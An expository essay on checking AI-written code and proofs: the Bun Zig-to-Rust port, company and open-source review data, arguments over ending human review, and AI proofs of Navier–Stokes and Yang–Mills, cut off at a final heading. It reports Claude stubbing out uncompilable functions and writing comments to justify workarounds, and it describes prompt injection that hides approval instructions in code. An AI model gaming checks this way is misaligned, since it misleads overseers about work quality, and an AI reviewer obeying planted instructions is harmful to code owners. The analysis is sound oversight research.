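*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from Google and Microsoft in 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of their new code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company where AI's share of proposed changes rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026. All these figures come from the companies themselves, and they don't show how much a person contributed. An engineer may have rewritten half of a change that the company credits to AI.

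### The port of Bun

In May 2026, AI agents wrote more than a million lines for a single change to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun gets about 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes.

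*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

A typical reading rate in the literature on software inspection is 200 lines an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or 67 working weeks, to read 535,496 lines once. The Rust version was longer, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 5,000 hours. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take six and a half hours to read.

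Sumner read a lot of the code with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but he doesn't say how many hours he spent. Even if he had read for 16 hours a day, he would have covered about 35,000 lines, or 3.5% of the change. He must therefore have accepted most of it on other evidence.

The main evidence was an outcome test using Bun's existing test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript, which is not the language of either the old version or the new one, so the same tests worked on both. It makes more than a million checks on each of the three operating systems for which Sumner gives figures. He merged the port only after every test had passed on all six supported platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running. According to Sumner, nobody skipped or deleted a test.

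He also delegated review to two further copies of Claude, which examined every change before the agents committed it. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Some new code had compiled and looked plausible, but one reviewer noticed that it would free memory that a library was still using, and that the library would then free the same memory again.

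The compiler added a limited machine check by enforcing Rust's memory rules everywhere except in passages the programmer marks "unsafe". In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in such passages. A person could read those lines in about 135 hours, although whether an unsafe line is sound often depends on the code around it.

Sumner spent much of his effort supervising the process. When he asked Claude to make every part of the program compile, it replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. It also began writing long comments to defend its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

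### Faults that the checks missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults introduced by the port, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a statement that checks whether a condition holds. In Zig, Bun's assertions always ran. The Rust equivalent that Claude chose does not run in the released version of a program, and neither does any code inside it. This assertion also added a file to a list, so a feature that reloads web pages during development worked in test builds but sometimes failed in released ones. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed the fault.

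A careful reader would probably have caught another fault. Claude had set a limit to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment saying the value was temporary. As a result, Bun could store only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects needed more.

Nineteen faults in a million lines are very hard to find by sampling. If each fault sat on a single line and the reader recognised every fault she read, she would have to read nearly 150,000 random lines for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take about 740 hours.

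The count of 19 includes only known faults. After the merge, Bun's developers ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed some 100 billion automatically generated inputs to the parts of Bun that interpret files. Those inputs led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed. The port has also been used heavily, since Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the tool. By Sumner's count, the port fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, so it probably made Bun more reliable overall.

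Few projects could copy this approach safely. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely points out that the rewrite needed an engineer who knew the codebase very well and an extremely robust set of tests. The rewrite also had an unusually complete specification, because the old program showed what the new one should do in almost every situation. A team adding a new feature has no comparable reference to check it against.

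### One company's review records

Most of the changes at the company that He and colleagues studied were far smaller. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. The company did not limit its engineers' spending on AI tools. Its records from January 2024 to April 2026 cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

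Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because early adopters were already much more productive. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI. People started in different months, so colleagues whose AI use didn't change in a given month served as the comparison. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. The basic equation is

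log(y) = α + β₁ × Adopted + β₂ × Post + ε

where y is the number of pull requests a developer opens in a month and α is a constant for that developer. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer uses AI, Post is 1 after June 2025, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. β₁ then measures the change that comes with using AI. A stricter version replaces Post with a separate constant for every calendar month.

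The design assumes that, without AI, adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. If everyone responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and this raised the number of pull requests by 10%, the comparison would remove that 10% because it affected both groups. Splitting would still distort the result if only the most eager developers did it, and did so in the month they adopted AI. He and colleagues found no sign of splitting, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

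The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use, made up of a 12% rise when a developer starts using AI and a further gain as use accumulates. The size of the effect is uncertain. Productive developers may use AI more because they have more to do, and one alternative method found no statistically significant effect of adoption.

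The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

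The counts changed more than these percentages did, because there were 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the percentages apply to the same dates, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. People at the company were therefore reviewing more code than before, but also leaving far more of it to AI.

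The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number approved without comment. A reviewer with twice as many changes, many of them longer, is probably giving each one less attention. However, a reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong, or finding that an AI reviewer has already raised the point.

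Changes that did get a written human comment also took longer to merge. Before the increase in volume, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Merge times across the whole company recovered because more changes were merged without a written human comment. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

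The review figures are trends for the whole company, with no similar company without AI for comparison. They don't come from the staggered comparison used to estimate output. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and had many new codebases, where the gains in output were largest, so reviewers elsewhere may have had a smaller increase in code to review.

### Slow and rare damage

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier one fell slightly, whereas it might have risen if the remaining review had become much worse at catching faults. After adjusting for the larger number of changes developers were submitting, He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within a week. They describe the share of pull requests merged as essentially flat, though in their figures it fell from 91% to 85%.

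The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers would keep it high even if the code got worse. Reverts are better evidence, since someone has to notice a problem after the merge. But they mostly reflect problems that appear soon and are traceable to a particular change. Developers may also fix a fault in a new pull request instead of reverting the old one, which is probably easier now that AI can write the fix.

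Rare faults would hardly affect the revert rate even if they were serious. The company labelled about 59,000 pull requests as AI-written. If one in 10,000 human-written changes caused a major security breach and AI-written changes were twice as likely to cause one, the AI-written changes would cause about six more breaches than the same number of human-written changes. Reverting all six changes would raise the revert rate among AI-written changes by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice in the data.

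The study was too short to show damage that builds slowly. AI did not write most of the company's code changes until the final months, so its engineers had little time to discover whether the new code was hard to extend. In earlier research on open-source projects, He and colleagues found that the AI coding tool Cursor sped up development only briefly but caused a lasting increase in complexity. However, they cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble building on code that others had written with AI's help than on code written without it.

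He and colleagues estimate that AI, at the company's April 2026 levels of use, raised bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. This could be an early sign of trouble if the extra fixes repaired new bugs that AI had introduced, but they may instead have cleared a backlog of old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right.

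### Reviews in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their reviews, so researchers can examine what AI reviewers write and how developers respond. Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, covering 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation was about a specific block of changed code. An AI agent started 56% of the conversations.

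Some comments included replacement code that the author could accept. Developers adopted 56.5% of these suggestions when a person made them and 16.6% when an AI agent did. AI agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so the projects adopted a similar number from each, roughly 14,600 from AI agents and 14,500 from people. That left about 73,000 AI suggestions and 11,000 human ones unadopted.

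AI agents made an even larger share of the suggestions that Zhong and colleagues classed as fixing defects. At the adoption rates they report, projects adopted about 5,500 of these fixes from AI and 330 from people. These counts overstate AI's share of the defects that reviewers found, because people often describe a defect in words and leave the code's author to write the fix. Still, projects would be unlikely to adopt so many fixes from AI reviewers that contributed little of use.

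Zhong and colleagues also looked at 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but were not adopted. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of these cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In another 24%, the developer fixed the issue differently, so the AI had probably found a real problem. The adoption rate therefore understates how useful the comments were. However, 85 to 87% of conversations started by an AI agent ended after its first comment, often with no record of whether the comment was right.

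The two adoption rates come from reviews of different code, and AI may have written some of the comments posted from human accounts. GitHub doesn't record which version of an AI agent wrote a comment, so the results may not apply to current models. AI review seems to have worked better at OpenAI. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that an AI model reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories and that 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. That figure leaves out comments that nobody reacted to, and a positive reaction doesn't mean the comment was correct.

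Checking an AI reviewer's comment can take a long time. Trębacz, who worked on OpenAI's system, describes dismissing comments on her own code and discovering only after an hour of investigation that the model was right. She also reports that developers are starting to treat the AI's approval as proof that code is safe to deploy. The same model writes and reviews code at OpenAI, so it may be poor at noticing its own faults, as the experiments on shared blind spots would suggest. In public projects, Zhong and colleagues found that the agent was reviewing its own code in 94% of the conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written code.

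Discussing AI-written code seems to take human reviewers more effort than discussing human-written code. Their conversations about AI-written code ran 11.8% longer. These conversations were also less likely to end in a related change after the first round of human comments (17.5% compared with 47.6%). In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request and then explained that it couldn't create one.

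*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correct change can still be hard to review, for example if it arrives without a reason, test results or anyone who will maintain it. Someone who writes code by hand usually has to work out most of this anyway, but someone who submits an agent's code may not have done so, which leaves it to the reviewer.

Rahman and colleagues cite research by Duma and colleagues, which found that many AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. When people did take part, they were often directing the agent rather than independently checking its work. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study in which 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions. Most of these policies allowed such contributions, but 74% required some human involvement.

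### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that requiring human review is a mistake because AI agents can now serve all its purposes, including finding defects, enforcing a consistent style and spreading knowledge among colleagues. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for useful comments. An agent can review every change immediately, run the tests and propose a repair.

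He compares this with human review in practice, citing research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly corrected style, suggested small improvements and asked questions, and seldom found deep errors in logic. AI-written code is harder to review because it tends to look right. Reviewers then approve it because the tests pass and careful scrutiny would take too long. Their approval gives a false sense of security, and the review still delays the work.

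Monperrus's position is less extreme than his paper's title suggests. He would still have people review high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a responsible person. Agents would approve other changes and refer any they were unsure about to a person.

The records from He and colleagues' company support Monperrus's description of human review better than his claim about replacing it with agents. Reviewers there responded to the extra work mainly with silent approvals. But Monperrus presents no new data on whether agents catch the faults that people catch. His evidence comes partly from tests in which agents fix reported bugs, and fixing a bug that someone has already described is easier than noticing one in code that looks fine.

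Monperrus answers several objections, including that a person who is unsure about a change will usually admit it, while a language model may approve it. He would require several independent agents to agree, and would train them to abstain when uncertain. This should help, but less than one might expect from the number of agents, because leading models tend to make the same mistakes.

Those common mistakes are especially worrying in security, where an agent may overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. Monperrus proposes having models that specialise in security do these reviews. They might well find more vulnerabilities, but somebody would have to test whether they overlook different kinds from the models that wrote the code.

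An attacker can also tell the reviewing agent to approve a change by hiding the instruction in a comment or variable name. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem, known as prompt injection, and that human reviewers have no equivalent weakness. He suggests only that organisations plan for it. For open-source projects, which accept code from strangers, this alone seems a good reason to keep a person involved.

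Monperrus addresses the objection that only people can judge whether a change fits a system's long-term design. Reviewers of individual pull requests rarely did this anyway, Monperrus argues, and design documents and separate architecture reviews are better places for it. That is probably true of a team whose engineers write the code and know it well. But if agents write and approve most changes, the people in the architecture review may no longer know how the system works. Monperrus suggests that agents could explain the code on demand, though people would then be relying on the agents' account of it.

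A change that collects more data about users may work perfectly and still violate their privacy, and if an agent approved it, it may be unclear who is responsible. Monperrus would address such questions when setting requirements and by monitoring the software after release. Agents would also refer doubtful changes to a person, though this works only if they recognise that a change is doubtful.

A company could test this by having people fully review a random sample of the changes that agents approved without referring them to a person. If reviewers found no serious fault in 300 changes, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such changes contained a serious fault that its reviewers would recognise. Reviewing 300 changes would take about 90 hours at 200 lines an hour and 61 lines per change, the median at the company that He and colleagues studied. Large changes would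 add to that time. A fault rate of just under 1% would still be too high for software that controls a power station.

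## Case records: AI-generated mathematical proofs

Reading a random sample of code changes can show that serious faults are rare. Mathematicians hold proofs to a stricter standard, because one false step can invalidate everything that depends on it. Until the 1970s, they checked proofs by reading them, and accepted a theorem as proved once enough competent people had followed the argument.

### Computer proofs before AI

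Human checking of mathematical proofs was never perfect. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border match. Percy Heawood found a gap in the proof eleven years later, but still used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976, using a computer. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer showed that a smaller map would also need five colours, which is a contradiction. The calculations took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and no referee could repeat them by hand.

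In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. He sent the *Annals of Mathematics* about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data, and the journal appointed 12 referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it anyway. Hales wanted more certainty, so he led a project to rewrite the whole proof in a form that a machine could check, which his team finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

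### What Lean verifies

Many mathematicians now use Lean to check proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step, and a file that passes is said to "compile". The kernel checks a machine's proof the same way as a person's, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the author. But she still has to confirm that the author hasn't added convenient axioms or used the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

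People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the author claims, and this is easy to get wrong. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, which avoids a lot of special handling. The statement "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, because x = 0 satisfies it. The research organisation Epoch AI had an AI write 18 of the 68 formal problem statements in one of its mathematics benchmarks, and warned that errors may remain because its staff are not Lean experts.

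Checking a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, and reading is a poor way to find errors in AI proofs. In early 2026, mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought the systems had together solved perhaps eight. They had also produced thousands of pages of garbage, some of it with a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. A referee who skims such calculations, as most people do, would miss the mistake, whereas a proof assistant's kernel checks every step.

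### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most famous AI proof that Lean has checked concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, or resistance to flow, while f is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years nobody knew whether these equations allowed a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

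OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found a proof. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents tried to prove that the motion of a fluid always stays smooth, and others looked for a blow-up, where it stops being smooth. About 100 agents found a blow-up in the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

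The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and grows longer and thinner as it spins faster. Its speed grows without limit, but the fast region shrinks quickly enough to keep the total energy finite. The large terms in the equations cancel almost exactly, and a smooth external force balances what remains.

GPT-6 Astra then wrote and checked a Lean version of the proof in 17 hours. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise it, or more than 60 years of full-time work for one person. The estimate is rough, but even a tenth of it would be over six years.

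OpenAI published the Lean code with a 166-page manuscript. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the result but had learned very little from it two weeks later. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the code compiled as expected, so mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct. But he complained that the manuscript didn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how an idea in one place was useful in another. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any understanding from it. NPR estimated that the computing cost $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

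Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a similar approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of knowing more about their work than it admitted and of offering him authorship only if he dropped Alpöge. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs, but concedes that anonymised data from their use of its products may have helped improve its models.

A separate argument is about whether the agents proved the right theorem. Clay's official statement of the problem allows four answers, labelled A to D. A and B require a proof that motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force. C and D require a blow-up, but let the solver choose a smooth outside force. The agents proved C and D, which leaves open whether A and B are true. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists want to know what happens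 without a force, and Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers that problem unsolved. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without a highly contrived force.

Diego Córdoba, whose earlier work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach, defends including a force, since every known fluid is subject to one. But nothing in nature exerts a force like the one in the proof. Clay's wording, written 26 years earlier, allowed an answer that most specialists weren't looking for, much as a careless specification for a sorting program allows it to return an empty list.

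### Two versions of the argument

A month after the announcement, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean code does not follow its manuscript. The paper distinguishes translating a written argument into Lean from using it as a guide to produce any Lean proof of the theorem, two tasks that people tend to confuse. An AI that must produce code that compiles will revise its attempt until Lean accepts it. If the written argument contains an error, the AI can succeed only by finding a different argument.

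They demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to put their argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily have concluded that the original argument was sound.

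In the Navier–Stokes manuscript they examined two estimates closely. One concerns an operation N⁻¹, which undoes taking the derivative of a function F in a fixed direction. The two versions limit the size of the result as follows:

manuscript: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, and C and K don't depend on F. The manuscript splits F into waves. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k, while each extra derivative of F in the bound divides the wave's contribution by about k. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink like 1/k³, fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean code uses a series that shrinks like 1/k⁴, so it needs a fifth extra derivative and proves a weaker result than the manuscript's lemma.

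The second estimate limits an effect of the pressure. The Lean code uses a different method from the manuscript and reaches a different bound. This bound depends on how sharply the velocity varies from place to place, a quantity absent from the manuscript's bound.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. The weaker first estimate must be enough for the final theorem, since the code compiles, and a person formalising the proof might have made the same change. But because the code differs from the manuscript, no machine has checked the version meant for people to read. The manuscript could contain a false lemma that the Lean code avoids.

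They also argue that faithful translation is harder, in general, than deciding whether a program ever finishes, because the meaning of a mathematical text can depend on problems that no program can solve. Like Rice's theorem, this concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a careful team matching one manuscript to its code. Their own comparison combined delegated review with manual inspection. After they told GPT-6 Astra which estimate they suspected, it described each of the two discrepancies in just over three minutes. They call the manual checking "delicate and highly time consuming" but don't say how many hours it took.

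According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen agrees that the Lean code probably solves the problem. The theorem therefore seems to be proved, but the manuscript needs the same refereeing as any other paper. Shortly after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof. Clay's rules require publication and a wait of at least two years, so the lack of acceptance doesn't indicate doubt about the proof. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

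### Yang–Mills and the choice of theorem

On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists trust the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had shown that it makes mathematical sense without approximations. Showing this is the first part of another Millennium Prize Problem. According to the announcement, as quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model finished a written proof on 9 September and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October.

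Five physicists reviewed the work before its release. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean code is about a million lines long and the written proof is 1,147 pages, which the reviewers did not claim to understand fully. Reading the code would take one person about 5,000 hours, the same as for the port of Bun. The reviewers instead checked that the definitions and the main statement were the standard ones and that the code agreed with the informal account. They said they were satisfied on 10 November, 15 days after the announcement.

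This shorter check found a problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in their account of the review, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Even if every step of the first version had been valid, the announcement would have gone beyond what the theorem established.

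The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the announcement still claims too much. It quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes this type of existence proof unless the solver also establishes certain properties of the theory. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote that description. Jaffe was among the five reviewers, and Witten called the proof a very important milestone. Their approval makes it hard to dismiss the result as a stunt, but a result can be important without meeting the official conditions. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle the disagreement, which is about which theorem the problem requires.

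The reviewers held back the written proof until 25 November, when they released it with all their remaining material, marked as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues argue that the weak theorem showed the value of checking before release. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post by the same critic, objects that secrecy kept outsiders from examining the argument and so left OpenAI's claims unchallenged for a month. Both points would have been weaker if OpenAI had waited for the review before announcing anything.

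The reviewers also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. Lean can't check attribution either. A similar complaint followed OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from August 2026 that each came with a Lean proof. The mathematician Miller told Scientific American that the result on packing balls in high dimensions presented an argument as new, although he and a collaborator had published it in 2016.

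### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, its largest release. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and kept the results it thought significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard. Even at one week per manuscript, an expert would need about 14 years to check them all.

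OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs. A company representative said that about half the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, relaying a Retraction Watch report. So perhaps half have a formal proof, though "full verification" might cover other checks. Coverage seems uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

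OpenAI had warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, and the first errors came to light within a day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an outdated citation. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, so this figure depends on how thorough the audit was as well as on how many errors there were. Formalisation would probably have exposed the sign error, unless the AI had found another argument without saying so.

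Outsiders made slow progress inspecting the manuscripts. Infobae reports that the list of abstracts alone takes up about 40 pages, and that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even that overwhelming. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him, and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a referee. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol to review one of the best-known claims. The reply described the claim as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. This did not help her tell whether the proof was sound, since the reply might have been based on how unlikely the claim sounded.

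OpenAI received public advice on how to handle the release a week beforehand. After 25 Fields medallists signed a protest against the conduct of AI companies, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that its members take no payment from AI companies and, beyond ordinary confidentiality, signed nothing that limits what they may say in public.

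AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the norm that anyone who publishes a mathematical paper should understand its argument, have verified it personally and take full responsibility for it. AI has upset this norm because a person can now publish an argument that an AI system wrote without doing any of these things. Drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It said companies that do so anyway should publish results promptly, disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power, and avoid using mathematics as marketing.

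OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published estimates of the computing power, summaries of the model's reasoning and the number of problems attempted, but not the prompts or the model's name. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. It could then have published the reliable results promptly without asking mathematicians to sort them from the rest, although the Lean proofs would not have made the manuscripts easier to read.

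### Truth without understanding

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. If a formal proof shows that an equation has a solution, anyone may rely on that solution in later work. But someone who understands why the theorem holds can say which assumptions matter and whether the method might work on a related problem. Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem gave Heawood a method he could use. The 1976 proof of the theorem was correct, but 50 years later nobody has found one that a person can check without a computer.

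Some mathematicians are hopeful that people will work out the ideas in AI proofs once the results are available. Litt thinks even a great advance in AI need not change his job, because that job is already to try to understand things. Gómez-Serrano believes the Navier–Stokes proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". The proof that the method can't work without a contrived force appeared within ten days of OpenAI's announcement, and specialists learned something from it about why the blow-up happens. This quick progress fits the history of the Navier–Stokes result. Its basic approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so specialists already knew what to look for.

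AI may also help with the explaining. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to derive written accounts of the proof from it. But as Bastounis and colleagues point out, someone then has to check that the written account matches the code, which is the original translation problem in reverse. A clear and convincing account could still describe a different argument from the one in the code.

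Maynard is more doubtful. He argues that the purpose of the Navier–Stokes problem was the human understanding behind an answer, and that OpenAI's rush wasted a chance to show how people and AI could work together. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* finds that the Yang–Mills material contains few of the new ideas the subject needs. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* raises a longer-term worry. If a company can spend millions of dollars to finish a problem as soon as it hears of progress, mathematicians have reason to keep their work secret until it is complete, even though the field depends on experts sharing early ideas and learning from one another.

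In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should respond. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the libraries of definitions on which Lean proofs depend. It also recommends that universities expand publication formats for exposition and change what they reward, because the relative value of different kinds of mathematical work is shifting. Explaining a proof may become a larger contribution than finding one if companies can produce proofs in hours.

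The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs are probably easier to understand than many future ones will be, because both extend programmes that people had started. Witten thinks that ten mathematicians like Tadeusz Balaban, who developed the Yang–Mills techniques in the 1980s, could have finished the Yang–Mills proof by the 1990s. A proof that did not build on a human programme would give specialists much less to start from and would be harder to review, even with a Lean certificate. The five physicists noticed that OpenAI's first theorem was too weak because they knew what a Yang–Mills theory has to satisfy. In a subject that only AI systems had studied, there might be nobody who knew enough to notice a similar weakness.

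## Case records: AI-run experiments and research

No program can certify an experiment the way one can check every step of a formal proof. Someone has to judge whether the experiment was a sensible way to answer the question and whether the data support the conclusion, and find out whether the researchers left out failed attempts. The published paper may give no sign of these. Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless treatments, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. She has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. If she writes up only that result, anyone who repeats her calculations on the same data will get the same numbers and won't learn about the other 19 tests.

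Experts also disagree about which research is good. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance at a conference is therefore weak evidence that an AI-written paper is sound, especially if the developer submitted many papers and mentioned only the one that got in.

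### Research graded by the original authors

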